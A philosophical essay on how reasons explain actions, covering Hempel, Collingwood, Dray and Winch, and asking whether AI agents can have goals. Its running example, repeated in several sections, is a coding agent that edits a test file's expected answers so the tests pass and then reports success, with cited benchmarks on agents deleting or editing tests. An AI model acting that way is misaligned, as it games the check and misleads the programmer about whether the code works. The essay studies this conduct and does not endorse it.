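# Intentional and Causal Explanation of Action, and Whether Artificial Agents Have Goals

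## What it is to explain an action

The philosophy of action studies what people do, as opposed to what happens to them, and what explains their actions. We usually explain what someone did by citing part of her point of view, such as what she believed, wanted, intended or planned, or what she took the rules to require. This is an intentional explanation. For example, a woman crosses a road because she wants to post a letter and the postbox is on the far side. A causal explanation cites what produced something, and it is not limited to people's actions. A hard frost, for instance, explains a burst pipe. Causalists hold that explaining an action by the agent's reasons is a kind of causal explanation. Anti-causalists hold that it does something else, such as showing how the action made sense to the agent.

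The same vocabulary has spread to machines. Programmers say that a chess program is trying to protect its king, or that a coding assistant wants to get the tests to pass. People who talk this way often predict the machine's behavior well, but they may still be speaking loosely. We therefore need to ask whether reasons explain actions as causes explain their effects, and what justifies saying that a machine has a goal. These questions are connected because if we know how reasons explain human action, we also know what would have to be true of a machine for the same kind of explanation to apply to it.

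### Actions and events

Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what is left over if we subtract the fact that someone's arm goes up from the fact that she raises it. On a common though contested reading, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, the puzzle is to find the extra factor that makes some risings of an arm actions but is missing when a sleeper's arm jerks up because someone tickles her. Descartes, Hobbes and Hume all gave roughly the same answer, that a desire or an act of will causes the movement. Modern versions say that an intention causes it. Some critics doubt that raising an arm is a bodily movement plus a separable mental ingredient. If they are right, there is no extra factor to find.

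The verb "to do" is a poor guide to what counts as an action. People cough, blush and sneeze, and in a weak sense they do these things, but they are usually passive throughout. A spider walking across a table is active in a stronger sense, because it controls the leg movements that carry it along. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* separates several levels: involuntary behaviour, goal-directed activity like the spider's, intentional action, and the autonomous acts of self-conscious agents. Something may therefore pursue a goal without doing anything for a reason in the full human sense.

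An intentional action is something an agent does for a reason or with an aim. Whether behaviour is intentional depends on how we describe it. Suppose the woman, in crossing the road, holds up a cyclist she has not noticed. Her steps are intentional when described as crossing the road, but unintentional when described as holding up the cyclist. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the philosophers Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson both held that an event is an action only if it is intentional under some description.

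Philosophers also use "intentionality" in a wider and rather unfortunate technical sense, to mean being about something. The woman's belief that there is a postbox across the road and her wish to reach it are both about the postbox. She need not have acquired the belief on purpose, and she can hold it while sitting still. The sentences in her letter are also about things, though a letter does nothing intentionally. Intentional action thus seems to involve states that have intentionality, but many things that have intentionality never act.

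### Kinds of reason

"Her reason" is ambiguous. In a more detailed version of the case, the woman knows that the letter must catch today's post, that there is also a bakery across the road, and that she is out of bread. She crosses to post the letter. She has the bread in mind, but it plays no part in why she crosses.

A normative reason is a consideration that justifies doing something, or at least counts in favour of it, whether or not anyone acts on it. The post and the bread were both reasons the woman had, in the sense that she was aware of them and could have acted on them. The reason she acted on, the post, was her operative reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) has a similar case of someone who vacuums early in the morning. She will have no time later, and the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. She may take both to be reasons and act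 on only one. It is hard to say what makes that reason the operative one, and Davidson's argument that reasons are causes begins from this question.

An action's justifying and operative reasons can be entirely different. In *Reasons and motivation*, Parfit (1997) imagines jumping into a canal because of a false belief. He has a motive for jumping, but nothing really favours it. If the canal is frozen and he has not noticed, there is also a reason against jumping, but it does not influence him. An observer can therefore know what would justify an action without knowing why someone did it, or know why someone did it without having shown that it was a good idea.

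A further distinction is between the reason an agent acts on and the reason that explains the action. Othello kills Desdemona for her supposed infidelity. She was not unfaithful, so many philosophers would say that the killing is explained by the fact that he believed she was. Davidson took an agent's reason to be a pair of mental states, a desire and a belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is now a minority view of the reasons people act on, partly because Othello deliberates about Desdemona and not about his own beliefs. This matters for causalism because a state of believing is at least the right sort of thing to produce a movement, whereas it is hard to see how an infidelity that never happened could produce anything.

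### The covering-law model

We need some idea of how causes explain before we can ask whether reasons explain in the same way. The dominant view in the mid-twentieth century was the covering-law model, and the philosopher of science Carl Hempel gave its standard statement. *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation* (Hempel 1962) contains his simplest example, a metal lid stuck on a glass jar. The lid comes off easily after the jar has stood in warm water for a short while. Metal expands more than glass for the same rise in temperature, and for a time the lid is also hotter than the glass beneath it, so the lid expands more than the neck of the jar.

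The explanation has two sorts of premise. Statements C₁, …, Cₖ describe particular facts: the jar is glass, the lid is metal, the lid fitted tightly at room temperature, the jar went into hot water. Statements L₁, …, Lᵣ are general laws about heat transfer and expansion. Together they entail E, the statement that the lid loosened. The laws "cover" the event. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, laid down four conditions for such an explanation:

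- E follows logically from the premises.
- The premises include general laws, and the derivation fails without them.
- Observation or experiment can, at least in principle, test the premises.
- The premises are true.

Not every true generalisation is a law. In one of Hempel's examples, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* repeats, every member of a certain school board in 1964 is bald. That generalisation would not explain why any one of them is bald. It has proved very difficult to say exactly what separates laws from accidental generalisations like this one. On the model, explanation and prediction also have the same logical form, so anyone who had the premises in time could have predicted the result.

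Hempel and Oppenheim thought that actions can be explained in the same way, even though an action is directed at a future goal and causes lie in the past. The goal itself is not a cause, they argued, since the agent may never reach it. When the woman starts to cross the road, she has not yet posted her letter, and she may never post it. But she already wants to post it and believes that crossing is the way to do so. This desire and belief therefore belong among the C's, along with the location of the postbox.

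The difficulty is in stating the laws, the L's. It is hard to say what law connects wanting to post a letter with crossing the road, since plenty of people want to post a letter and stay at home. A more careful version might say that anyone who wants something, believes that a certain act will secure it, and has no stronger reason against the act will do it if able. This may be a law that someone could discover by observation, or it may only spell out what wanting is. Hempel and Oppenheim discussed a collapse of American cotton prices in 1946, which newspapers traced to one frightened speculator and his imitators. They granted that nobody could yet state the relevant regularities of human behaviour precisely, and they called the explanation incomplete. They also warned that motives are easy to invent after the event. In their view, a motive explains an action only if there is a way to test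 for the motive and a law connecting it to the action.

One can reject this model and still accept causal explanation. Michael Scriven, a critic of Hempel, pointed out that "my knee hit the desk" explains perfectly well why the inkwell tipped over, without citing any law. Hempel replied that anyone who says "caused" tacitly claims that some law exists, even if they cannot state it. So whether reasons are causes is a separate question from whether anyone can derive actions from laws, although writers on both sides of the early debate tended to treat them as one.

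### Two cases

We can explain the woman's crossing by mechanism as well as by reasons. Light from the postbox reached her retinas, activity spread through the visual and motor areas of her brain, nerves fired, and muscles in her legs contracted in sequence. This explanation doesn't include the letter, and the question is whether it competes with the explanation by reasons.

Both explanations of her crossing, by her wish to post a letter and by her nerves and muscles, seem to be true. Yet a complete account of the nerves and muscles seems to leave no role for her wish. A causalist can reply that the wish is part of that physical process under another description, or depends on it. An anti-causalist can reply that "to post a letter" answers a different question, about the point of the crossing. On either reply, both explanations can be true. But some physical causes do rule out an intentional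 explanation. If an electrode in her spine had moved her legs, it would be false that she crossed to post a letter, even if she was holding the letter and fully intended to post it. The truth of an intentional explanation therefore depends partly on what happens in the body. In the late twentieth century, some writers took Benjamin Libet's experiments on brain activity to show that something like this is the normal condition, and that neural processes produce our actions while intentions have no effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most philosophers now think this conclusion rested on faulty conceptual and empirical grounds.

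The second case involves a language model, a large neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing. They then train it further by rewarding outputs that people or automatic checks rate well. To run the model as an agent, they use a program that carries out the commands the model writes, such as opening a file or running code, adds the results to the text, calls the model again, and repeats these steps until the task ends.

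A programmer tells an artificial agent to make a failing program pass its tests, which are short pieces of code that run the program and compare its output with the expected answers. Instead of fixing the fault in the program, the agent changes the expected answers in the test file to match what the program already produces, runs the tests, and reports success.

The example is realistic. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) describes agents that may delete failing tests instead of repairing the bug, and provides a benchmark for measuring such shortcuts. *EvilGenie* (Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) treats edits to the test files as one standard form of cheating and checks for them directly. *Building to the Test* (2026) reports a milder, related problem, described in its subtitle as coding agents that "deliver what you check, not what you requested". In that study, two commercial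 coding agents rebuilt a software component against a hidden set of 222 tests.

The explanation by reasons is that the agent edited the tests because its instructions were to get them to pass, and it took editing them to be a way of doing that. The explanation by mechanism is that the instruction, the code and the error messages passed through the network as numbers, and the network's weights, fixed by training, made a command to edit the test file more probable than the alternatives. One can extend the second explanation back to whatever in training gave the weights those values, perhaps rewards for passing tests.

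The threat of competition between the two explanations is more serious for the agent, because it is doubtful whether the agent has reasons at all. Nobody doubts that the woman had a reason, and the only puzzle is how it relates to her nerves. A sceptic will say that the mechanism fully explains the agent's behaviour and that talk of reasons is shorthand. But the woman's crossing has a mechanism too, so the sceptic needs to name a feature that her mechanism has and the agent's lacks. Where to look for that feature depends on one's view of reasons. If reasons explain by causing, the relevant feature would be states inside the network that represent the goal and drive the behaviour. If they explain by showing the point of an action, perhaps the pattern of behaviour matters more, or the agent's grasp of the rules it works under. Dennett's intentional stance requires even less machinery, since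 it bases the ascription of beliefs and desires on how well that ascription predicts behaviour.

Even if the sceptic is wrong, it would still be unclear which reason the agent acted on. It might have aimed to get a passing result by any means, believed the tests were wrong, or taken the instruction too literally. Any of these would explain the edit, and a programmer deciding whether to trust the agent again would want to know which reason it had.

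### Three phases of the debate

The philosophers Giuseppina D'Oro and Constantine Sandis divide the modern history of the first question into three phases, summarised in a review of their 2013 collection *Reasons and Causes* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Until 1963 the consensus was anti-causalist. Philosophers of action were interested in how historians and social scientists explain conduct, and treated the subject as continuous with the philosophy of social science. Davidson's paper of that year opened a causalist phase, in which philosophers turned to the metaphysics of mind and to how anything mental can cause anything physical. The third phase is an anti-causalist backlash, closer to moral philosophy, whose proponents doubt that reasons are desires and beliefs.

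The scheme is useful for orientation, with two qualifications. First, causalism predates the scheme's first phase. The early modern answer to Wittgenstein's puzzle was already causal, and *Reasons, actions, and the will*, subtitled "the fall and rise of causalism", credits Davidson with reinstating the view. Second, the backlash has not produced a new majority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still calls the causal theory possibly the most widespread account of intentional action.

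Philosophers dispute why causalism won in the 1960s. The usual explanation is that Davidson refuted the best argument against it. D'Oro, in *Reasons and causes*, a separate paper from the collection, argues that the arguments about action cannot fully explain the change, and that philosophers had meanwhile changed their assumptions about what philosophy is for. If she is right, some of the anti-causalist case from before 1963 lost support without being answered.

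## Reconstructing the agent's thinking in Collingwood and Dray

Much of that older anti-causalist case goes back to R. G. Collingwood (1889–1943), a British philosopher, historian of Rome and archaeologist. He held that we explain an action by working out the thinking it expresses, and that there is then no further cause to look for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robin George Collingwood* credits the philosopher William Dray with making this view the main answer to Hempel, who thought all sciences explain in the same way.

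Collingwood died before finishing his planned book on the subject. His former pupil T. M. Knox put together *The Idea of History* (1946) from lectures, published essays and parts of a draft. According to the editor's introduction to the 1993 revised edition, Knox left out Collingwood's draft chapters on action and on re-enactment. This may be one reason readers have disagreed so much about what Collingwood meant.

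### The outside and the inside of an event

Collingwood writes in *The Idea of History* that historians distinguish between the outside and the inside of an event. The outside is what we can describe in terms of bodies and their movements, such as Caesar and certain men crossing the Rubicon on a certain date. The inside is what we can describe only in terms of thought, in this case Caesar's defiance of Republican law. An action has both, unlike a landslide, which has only an outside. A historian who stops at the outside of an action has not yet found out what the action was.

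Scientists also look beyond the bare event, but for something different. A chemist who asks why a piece of litmus paper turned pink wants to know on what kinds of occasions litmus paper turns pink, whereas a historian who asks why Brutus stabbed Caesar wants to know what Brutus thought that made him decide to do it. Collingwood calls this thought the cause of the stabbing, but he regards it as the inside of the stabbing itself, not as a separate event. This is why he says of the historian, "When he knows what happened, he already knows why it happened."

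The remark seems too strong as it stands, since many people know that Brutus stabbed Caesar but not why. It is more plausible if knowing what happened includes knowing which action took place. Ahlskog and D'Oro, in *The Leopard Does Not Change Its Spots*, give the example of someone who opens a window. Whether she is letting air in or letting a fly out depends on her reasons, so describing her action in either of these ways already explains it. A thinner description, such as "she opened the window", doesn't explain why she did it.

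Karl Popper, who also defended the covering-law model, said that even when we explain Caesar's decision at the Rubicon by his ambition and energy, we rely on psychological generalisations, though they are too trivial to mention. Collingwood thought that such generalisations add nothing. If we already understand how and why Napoleon rose to power in revolutionary France, it does not help to hear that similar things have happened elsewhere. He also doubted that they hold for long. Feudal barons behaved in fairly constant ways, but only while feudal society lasted.

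Collingwood says that we use the same method to find out what a friend means in a letter, what a stranger crossing the street is thinking, or what we ourselves were thinking five minutes ago. The method therefore applies to the woman on her way to the postbox as well as to Caesar.

### Re-enacting a decision

Collingwood holds that a historian must think someone's thought again for himself to discover it, which he calls re-enactment. His example is a historian reading an emperor's edict in the Theodosian Code, a collection of Roman laws. Besides being able to translate the edict, Collingwood says, the historian must picture the situation as the emperor saw it, work out what could be done, and see the reasons for choosing one course over the others. In doing so he goes through the reasoning that led to the edict.

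Collingwood does not say what the edict was, so a fuller case is more useful. Dray, in *Laws and Explanation in History* (1957), takes one from the historian G. M. Trevelyan. In the summer of 1688 Louis XIV of France withdrew his military pressure from Holland. This left the Dutch ruler, William of Orange, free to invade England, where he took the throne from James II. Trevelyan calls the withdrawal the greatest mistake of Louis's life and asks why he made it. We can set out his answer as a piece of practical reasoning, that is, reasoning whose conclusion is something to do:

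1. Louis believed that William might land in England once the French threat to Holland eased. He had little wish to protect James, who had just refused his help and advice.
2. He had wanted for twenty years to see England neutralised by internal quarrels, and he wanted the Dutch out of the way while he attacked the Emperor Leopold in Germany.
3. He expected that a landing would bring civil war and long troubles to England, which would keep both countries busy.
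4. Withdrawing from Holland would therefore give him what he wanted, and keeping up the pressure would not.
5. So he withdrew.

A historian who thinks this through can see why Louis acted as he did and where he went wrong. The conclusion follows well enough from the rest, but step 3 was false, because the new regime in England was unexpectedly stable. Collingwood regards this sort of criticism as part of re-enactment. We cannot first establish what Louis thought and leave it to someone else to ask whether he was right, because following an argument means noticing whether its steps hold.

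### Three senses of "cause"

Collingwood's use of the word "cause" for Brutus's thought might seem to make him a causalist. In *An Essay on Metaphysics* (1940) he explains what he means by separating three senses of the word:

- In Sense I, what someone causes is the free and deliberate act of a conscious and responsible agent, and causing it means giving the agent a motive for it.
- In Sense II, a cause is an event or state of things that we can produce or prevent, and by doing so we produce or prevent its effect. The bite of a mosquito causes malaria, and overloading causes a boat to sink.
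- In Sense III, the cause necessitates the effect whatever else is the case, and the effect cannot happen without it.

Collingwood thought that Sense I came first historically, and that people derived the other senses from it by extending it from human acts to everything else and then requiring a stricter connection between cause and effect. Suppose a friend tells a man at a party that the last train is about to go, and he leaves. She caused him to leave in Sense I, because she gave him a motive and he made up his own mind. If she had instead put a sedative in his drink and he had fallen asleep, she would have caused his sleep in Sense II.

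A cause in Sense II is a condition that someone can control to produce or prevent an event, so people who control different conditions name different causes. In Collingwood's example, a car skids on a bend, hits the kerb and overturns. The driver says the cause was taking the corner too fast, the county surveyor says it was the surface or slope of the road, and the manufacturer says it was the design of the car. They may agree on all the facts. Each names the condition that he could have changed, out of the many without which the car would have stayed upright. Someone who could have changed none of these conditions cannot name a cause in this sense.

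In *Causal Laws and Causal Analysis*, a chapter of his book, Dray shows how little theory Sense II requires. Florence Nightingale could have discovered that dirt causes disease without knowing anything about germs. She only needed to see that disease fell when her nurses cleaned a hospital and rose again when they stopped.

Collingwood keeps Sense I for action as historians study it and rejects the other two. He rejects Sense III everywhere because he thinks it contradicts itself. He rejects Sense II for historical action because a causal statement of this kind is always general. If we say that overloading sank this boat, we commit ourselves to a general claim about boats. A statement in Sense I is about one case only. Saying that the news about the train gave this man a motive to leave implies nothing about what anyone else would have done.

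Dray accepts most of this but thinks Collingwood was wrong to exclude ordinary causes from history. Historians often pick out one condition as the cause because somebody could have changed it, and they can do so for a single event without generalising. They also sometimes rely on causal knowledge from the sciences. So Collingwood's argument shows at most that ordinary causes play a different role in history from the agent's reasons.

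Collingwood considered all of these senses equally legitimate. According to D'Oro's *The Autonomy of the Human Sciences* (2009), he held that each kind of inquiry rests on absolute presuppositions, basic assumptions that make its questions possible. Historians presuppose that people act on motives, whereas natural scientists presuppose that events fall under general laws. They answer different questions, so their answers do not compete. Many causalists would find this incomplete, since they also want to know what made the man's legs move.

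### Dray's rational explanation

Dray wanted to state Collingwood's idea in a form that a logician could assess. He called explaining an action by the agent's reasons "rational explanation". Such an explanation reconstructs the agent's calculation of what to do, given his aims and the circumstances as he saw them, and so shows that what he did was the thing to do. The agent's beliefs about his circumstances matter even when they are wrong. Withdrawing from Holland was the thing for Louis to do given what he expected, though not given the actual state of England.

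Dray does not mean that the agent's conclusion followed by strict deduction, or that Louis recited the steps to himself. People often see immediately what to do. The calculation is then the one they would have gone through if they had had time, or if someone had asked them afterwards to account for what they did. Dray admits that constructing calculations after the event is risky, and he wants historians to examine each one critically. Hempel and Oppenheim's warning about invented motives applies here too, so historians need independent evidence that the agent had the beliefs and aims used in the calculation.

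There is something general in a rational explanation. If withdrawing was the thing for Louis to do, it would also have been the thing to do for anyone else with the same aims and beliefs in the same position. Dray calls the general statement a principle of action and gives it this form:

When in a situation of type C₁ … Cₙ, the thing to do is x.

A principle of action resembles a covering law, but exceptions affect it differently. Hempel used the example of farmers who left the American dust bowl, which he explained by a law that populations tend to migrate when living conditions get worse. On Dray's approach, as Ahlskog and D'Oro set it out, the explanation rests on the principle that it is better to live where conditions are more favourable to life. If enough farmers had stayed, the law would be false, because it is a claim about what people do. The principle could still be correct, because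 it is a norm, and people can fail to live up to a norm without refuting it. The farmers who stayed may have been unreasonable, or they may have seen their situation differently, in which case the principle would not apply to them.

### Hempel's reply

Hempel thought that this was exactly what was wrong with it. Put schematically, Dray's explanation has two premises:

1. A was in a situation of type C.
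2. In a situation of type C, the thing to do is x.

It follows that x was the thing for A to do. It does not follow that A did x, since people often fail to do what would be sensible. Hempel required the premises of an explanation to give us good grounds for believing that the event occurred. Dray's premises do not meet this requirement, because they would be just as true if A had done nothing. Hempel therefore proposed a different argument, which *Explaining the Explainers* reproduces:

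1. A was in a situation of type C.
2. A was a rational agent.
3. In a situation of type C, any rational agent will do x.
4. Therefore A did x.

Here the conclusion does follow. But the argument no longer contains a norm, and premise 3 is a generalisation about what rational agents do. If Hempel is right, a rational explanation is a covering-law explanation after all.

Hempel held that premise 3 is an empirical claim, though it may seem true by definition because we would not call someone rational who did anything else. He argued that being rational is a complex disposition, rather like being magnetic. A magnetic bar attracts iron filings and also turns a compass needle. Each can serve as a test of magnetism, but the definition of magnetism does not guarantee that bars which pass one test also pass the other. That is a matter of fact. Similarly, calling Louis rational says something about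 how he will act in many kinds of situation, and experience could show that this claim is false.

Dray did not deny that people sometimes fail to do the sensible thing. He answered that Hempel's requirement presupposes the covering-law model, in which explaining an action means showing that it was to be expected. A historian puzzled by Louis's withdrawal usually knows already that it took place, so she does not need grounds for believing it. She is puzzled because she cannot see what he had to gain. Once she has followed his reasoning, her puzzle is solved, and it would not help her to learn that rational kings regularly do the same. On this view a rational explanation is complete as it stands, because it connects the action to the reasons by showing that they supported it.

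Hempel's argument also fits some cases poorly. Thomas Becket changed his whole way of life when he became Archbishop of Canterbury. *Explaining the Explainers* points out that people can revise or reject the policies they follow, and so they sometimes do improbable things. It is hard to believe that any rational agent in Becket's position would have done the same, yet his reasons may still make the change intelligible.

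The covering-law model has since lost most of its support. *Who's Afraid of the Big Bad Wolf*, a 2021 post on a University of Turku research blog, lists several reasons, including that explaining something rarely involves deducing it. Dray was therefore right to resist the demand for a law. But part of Hempel's objection does not depend on laws. Suppose Louis had all the reasons listed above but withdrew his troops in a fit of temper with James. The calculation would still show that withdrawing was the thing to do, but it would not be why he did it. Dray can reply that the calculation was not really Louis's, but he then has to say what makes a calculation the agent's own. Davidson later used this demand for the operative reason against the anti-causalists. Sandis (2015), in *One Fell Swoop*, notes that Davidson acknowledged a deep debt to Hempel and cited Dray's book as an example of the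 position he was attacking.

### The charge of telepathy

Critics also accused Collingwood, who had written of penetrating to the inside of events, of crediting historians with a mysterious power to look into other people's minds. Hempel made a milder version of the complaint. He allowed that historians may get ideas by imagining themselves in someone else's place, but held that a hypothesis reached this way still has to be tested. He also thought the method unnecessary, since a historian who cannot imagine being paranoid may still use abnormal psychology to explain a paranoid ruler's actions.

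Collingwood's account of evidence answers the charge of telepathy. He thinks we need evidence even for our own past thoughts. A man may remember walking in a garden at night, struggling with an idea, and recall the scent of the flowers and the breeze in his hair. If he relies on memory for the idea itself, he will probably substitute one that came to him later, as politicians do in their autobiographies when they describe the policies they once supported. To be sure of what he thought, he needs something like a letter he wrote or an action he did at the time. The historian needs the same kind of evidence about other people, so Collingwood is not claiming telepathic access to the thoughts of someone like Caesar.

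Ahlskog and D'Oro go further and treat "inside" as only a metaphor. In their view, the meaning of Caesar's crossing lay in what it amounted to under the laws of the Republic, just as a raised hand at an academic conference is a request to ask a question. The historian therefore needs an insider's knowledge of Rome but no access to what went on inside Caesar. This explains well how we know that the crossing was an act of defiance, but it fits Collingwood less well, since he says that the cause of an action is a thought in the mind of the person who did it. It also does not explain why Caesar chose to defy the law, which requires knowing his aims and beliefs as well as the rules. Still, we can reject the charge that historians would need telepathy without accepting this reading, because letters, speeches and actions are evidence of aims and beliefs too.

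D'Oro also separates re-enactment from simulation theory, a more recent view in psychology that we predict what other people will do by imagining ourselves in their position. Simulation theorists such as Alvin Goldman describe how people arrive at judgements about other minds, and experiments can help test whether they are right. On D'Oro's reading, Collingwood was asking what it means to explain something as an action at all. If so, Hempel's point about testing is correct, but it concerns how historians find and check their explanations and leaves open whether those explanations have to include a law.

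### What can be re-enacted

Collingwood claims that a historian who follows Euclid's proof performs the same act of thought as Euclid, not just a similar one. Suppose I think that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, let my attention wander for three seconds, and then return to the thought. He says that I have revived the same act rather than begun a new one. If an act of thought can survive that interval, he sees no reason why it should not survive the interval between Euclid and me. Many readers will find this hard to accept, but the explanation of action does not seem to need it. The historian only needs to follow the same argument as the agent, so that she can find the fault in it if it is a bad one.

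Collingwood holds that feelings, unlike thoughts, cannot be re-enacted. We shall never know, he says, how the flowers smelt in the garden of Epicurus, or how the wind felt to Nietzsche as he walked in the mountains. At best we can have similar experiences. Likewise, a historian can know that Louis was irritated with James, but she can't re-enact his irritation. She can, however, rethink his judgement that James was no longer worth protecting, and ask whether it was sound. Collingwood leaves sensation, feeling and appetite to psychology, so re-enactment cannot explain behaviour that comes from these alone.

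Collingwood does not, however, reserve thought for human beings, and he calls the belief that only humans think a superstition. The test is whether there is any thinking to follow. He would take seriously the idea that thought lies behind natural processes only if it helped us understand them better, and he believed that scientists could do without it. The coding agent that changed the expected answers in its test file is a harder case. The numbers passing through its network, like nerve impulses, are neither valid nor invalid. But a programmer can construct an argument for what it did: the task was to make the tests pass, changing the expected answers would make them pass, and so that was the thing to do. She can follow this argument and object that the tests were only a check on whether the program worked. She would still need evidence that the argument was the agent's and not just her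 own. If it was the agent's, she can re-enact its course of thought and judge it valid or invalid.

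## Explaining conduct by rules in Winch

Collingwood explained an action by the agent's thinking. Peter Winch (1926–1997), a British philosopher who drew on Wittgenstein's later work, asked what makes such thinking possible. Caesar could defy Republican law only because the law existed and he understood it. In *The Idea of a Social Science and Its Relation to Philosophy* (1958), Winch argues that all distinctively human conduct depends on rules in some similar way, and that we therefore cannot explain it the way natural scientists explain events.

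Sandis lists Winch's book as the fifth in a series of short volumes, most of them hostile to causalism, which Davidson later called a "neo-Wittgensteinian current of small red books". Sandis also quotes a contemporary reviewer who saw the book as a "declaration of independence of the social sciences from the natural".

### From meaning to rules

Winch starts with a man, N, who votes Labour because he thinks a Labour government is the most likely to preserve industrial peace. N has a reason and can state it. But Winch thinks behaviour can have meaning even if the agent has no reason for it. If N simply votes as his father and friends have always voted, and can offer no reason even when pressed, he has still cast a vote.

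Winch says that someone who puts a marked paper in a ballot box without understanding what this signifies is not voting, even if the papers of such people bring a government to power. Voters need some idea of what they are doing, and there must be institutions that make voting possible.

Winch then argues from meaning to rules:

1. Meaningful behaviour commits the agent to something further.
2. An agent can be committed only if something would count as keeping the commitment, so there must be a standard of going on in the same way.
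3. A standard of this kind is a rule.
4. So all meaningful behaviour is governed by rules.

Winch's example for the first step is a slip of paper in a book. I am using it as a bookmark only if I mean it to show me where to start reading again. I may never do so, but then there should be some explanation, such as that I forgot or got bored. Winch compares this to defining a word. If I point to a mountain and call it "Everest", I commit myself to using the word in the same way in future. But only a rule for using the word settles what the same way is, since when I pointed I could have been giving the name of that one mountain or the word for any mountain.

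These rules can be loose. A freethinking anarchist rejects the kind of strict, explicit rules that a monk lives by, but he still makes choices and may have good reasons for them. Winch thinks this is enough for the notion of a rule to apply.

### Following a rule and conforming to a regularity

Behaviour conforms to a regularity if a general description fits it. Someone follows a rule if she applies a standard that her behaviour can meet or fail to meet. The planets conform to Kepler's laws but don't follow them. If a planet strays from its predicted path, astronomers correct the prediction, whereas if a child says "I goed", her parents correct the child. *Winch on Following a Rule*, a paper critical of Winch, gives the example of birds in a flock. Their movements fit simple rules, such as keeping a constant distance from their neighbours, but observers have abstracted these rules from what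 the birds do.

Winch tests whether someone is applying a rule by asking whether it makes sense to speak of right and wrong ways to do what she is doing. She need not be able to state the rule, just as most people speak their own language correctly without being able to write its grammar.

The test comes from Wittgenstein's discussion of continuing a series of numbers. In Winch's version, A writes 1, 3, 5, 7 on a blackboard and asks B to go on. B writes 9, 11, 13, 15. A rejects this and says that each group of four numbers comes twice, so B should have repeated the first four before going on to 9. Nothing A had written ruled this out. We can make the point exact with two formulas for the nth term:

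- 2n − 1
- 2n − 1 + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)

The added product is zero when n is 1, 2, 3 or 4, so both formulas give 1, 3, 5, 7. When n is 5, the first gives 9 and the second gives 9 + 24 = 33. By multiplying the product by a suitable constant, we could make the fifth term any number we liked. We therefore can't tell from the first four terms which rule their author was following, or whether 33 would be a mistake.

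Winch then has B keep suggesting continuations, each of which A rejects and replaces with another. Eventually B can fairly say that A is not following a mathematical rule, even though some formula would fit everything A has written. A's only rule is to write something different from whatever B suggests. So the fact that a formula fits what someone has written is not enough to show that they are following it.

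Winch concludes that a person can follow a rule only if someone else could in principle point out her mistakes. Otherwise she could do whatever she liked and call it correct, and there would be no rule. She can still adopt a private rule, such as never reading after midnight, as long as others could understand it and tell whether she was keeping it.

### The trained dog

Suppose a dog has been taught not to eat until its owner says a certain word, and it waits. Winch says the dog has only been conditioned to respond in a certain way, whereas a person who has been taught something knows how to go on. In his view, we can say the dog has mastered a trick only because of its relation to human beings, who decide what the trick is.

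A person who has learned a rule can apply it in situations unlike those in which she learned it. Fairhurst (2019), in *Rules and Social Behavior in Peter Winch*, illustrates this with two people who are told to keep adding one. Both correctly write 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. When they are asked to start from 50, the first writes 50, 51, 52, but the second writes 0, 1, 2 again. Only the first was following the rule, while the second had picked up a habit that gave the right results as long as the task stayed the same. The second person lacks what Winch calls the possibility of reflection. Winch thinks that behavior without it is a blind habit or a response to a stimulus.

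The contrast with animals may be too sharp. *Winch on Following a Rule* cites the philosopher Michael Polanyi's observation that Pavlov's dogs did not snap at the bell as if it were food. They seem to have learned that the bell was a sign of food, rather than just transferring a reflex to a new stimulus. However, a dog that expects food can be disappointed without having broken any rule, so Winch could accept Polanyi's point and still distinguish the dog from the person who continues counting from 50.

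### Using the participants' concepts

A natural scientist uses the rules of her science to decide which events are of the same kind. A sociologist also has rules of inquiry, but the people she studies have rules too, and Winch holds that their rules determine what counts as doing the same thing. In the Gospel of Luke, a Pharisee thanks God that he is not like other men, and a tax collector asks God for mercy. To say whether they are doing the same kind of thing, we have to know what prayer is, which Winch says is a religious question. An observer who recorded only their postures and the length of their speeches could not answer that question.

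An explanation of someone's conduct must therefore use concepts that he could grasp. Winch applies this even to unconscious reasons. Suppose N fails to post a letter, and someone attributes this to unconscious resentment of the addressee for being promoted over his head. N may deny it, but the explanation makes sense only if N understands what it is for someone to be promoted over his head. Social scientists can use technical terms as long as these are connected to the participants' own concepts. Businessmen may never have heard of "liquidity preference", an economists' term for, roughly, the wish to hold wealth as cash. But an economist could not use the term without understanding money, profit and risk, which businessmen also understand.

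Successfully predicting what people do is not enough to understand it. Winch says that someone could know how probable each word of Chinese is in every context without understanding any Chinese, or even realising that it is a language. Lagerspetz and Ahlskog, in *Sixty-Five Years of an Idea*, apply the same point to war, which becomes unintelligible if we describe only the physical fighting and leave out the ideas of the people who wage it.

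Some critics, influenced by the American philosopher W. V. Quine, thought Winch treated meanings as hidden mental objects. Ahlskog and D'Oro reply, as they do in defending Collingwood, that Winch needs no such objects because his claim is about the form of the explanation, not what the mind contains. This seems right, since on Winch's account, other people must be able to check a rule.

### MacIntyre's criticism

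Alasdair MacIntyre, one of Winch's main critics, objected in a 1967 paper that many intelligible acts follow no rule. There is no right or wrong way to go for a walk, and going for one does not seem to commit a person to anything further. In *Following a Rule* (1989), Colwyn Williamson similarly objected that if smoking a pipe or looking for a lost sock involves following rules, Winch should be able to say which ones.

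Winch's argument seems to go wrong here. Fairhurst, following Williamson, points out that where there are rules there are right and wrong ways of doing things, but that having right and wrong ways of doing something does not imply that there are rules. Looking for a sock in the oven is usually a mistake, but only because the sock is unlikely to be there. Wittgenstein came to think that his early philosophy contained serious errors, and nobody thinks he meant that he had broken rules. Fairhurst also notes that a man at the ballot box who has no idea what he is doing passes Winch's test, because there is a right and a wrong way to mark his paper, although Winch himself says that the man is not voting.

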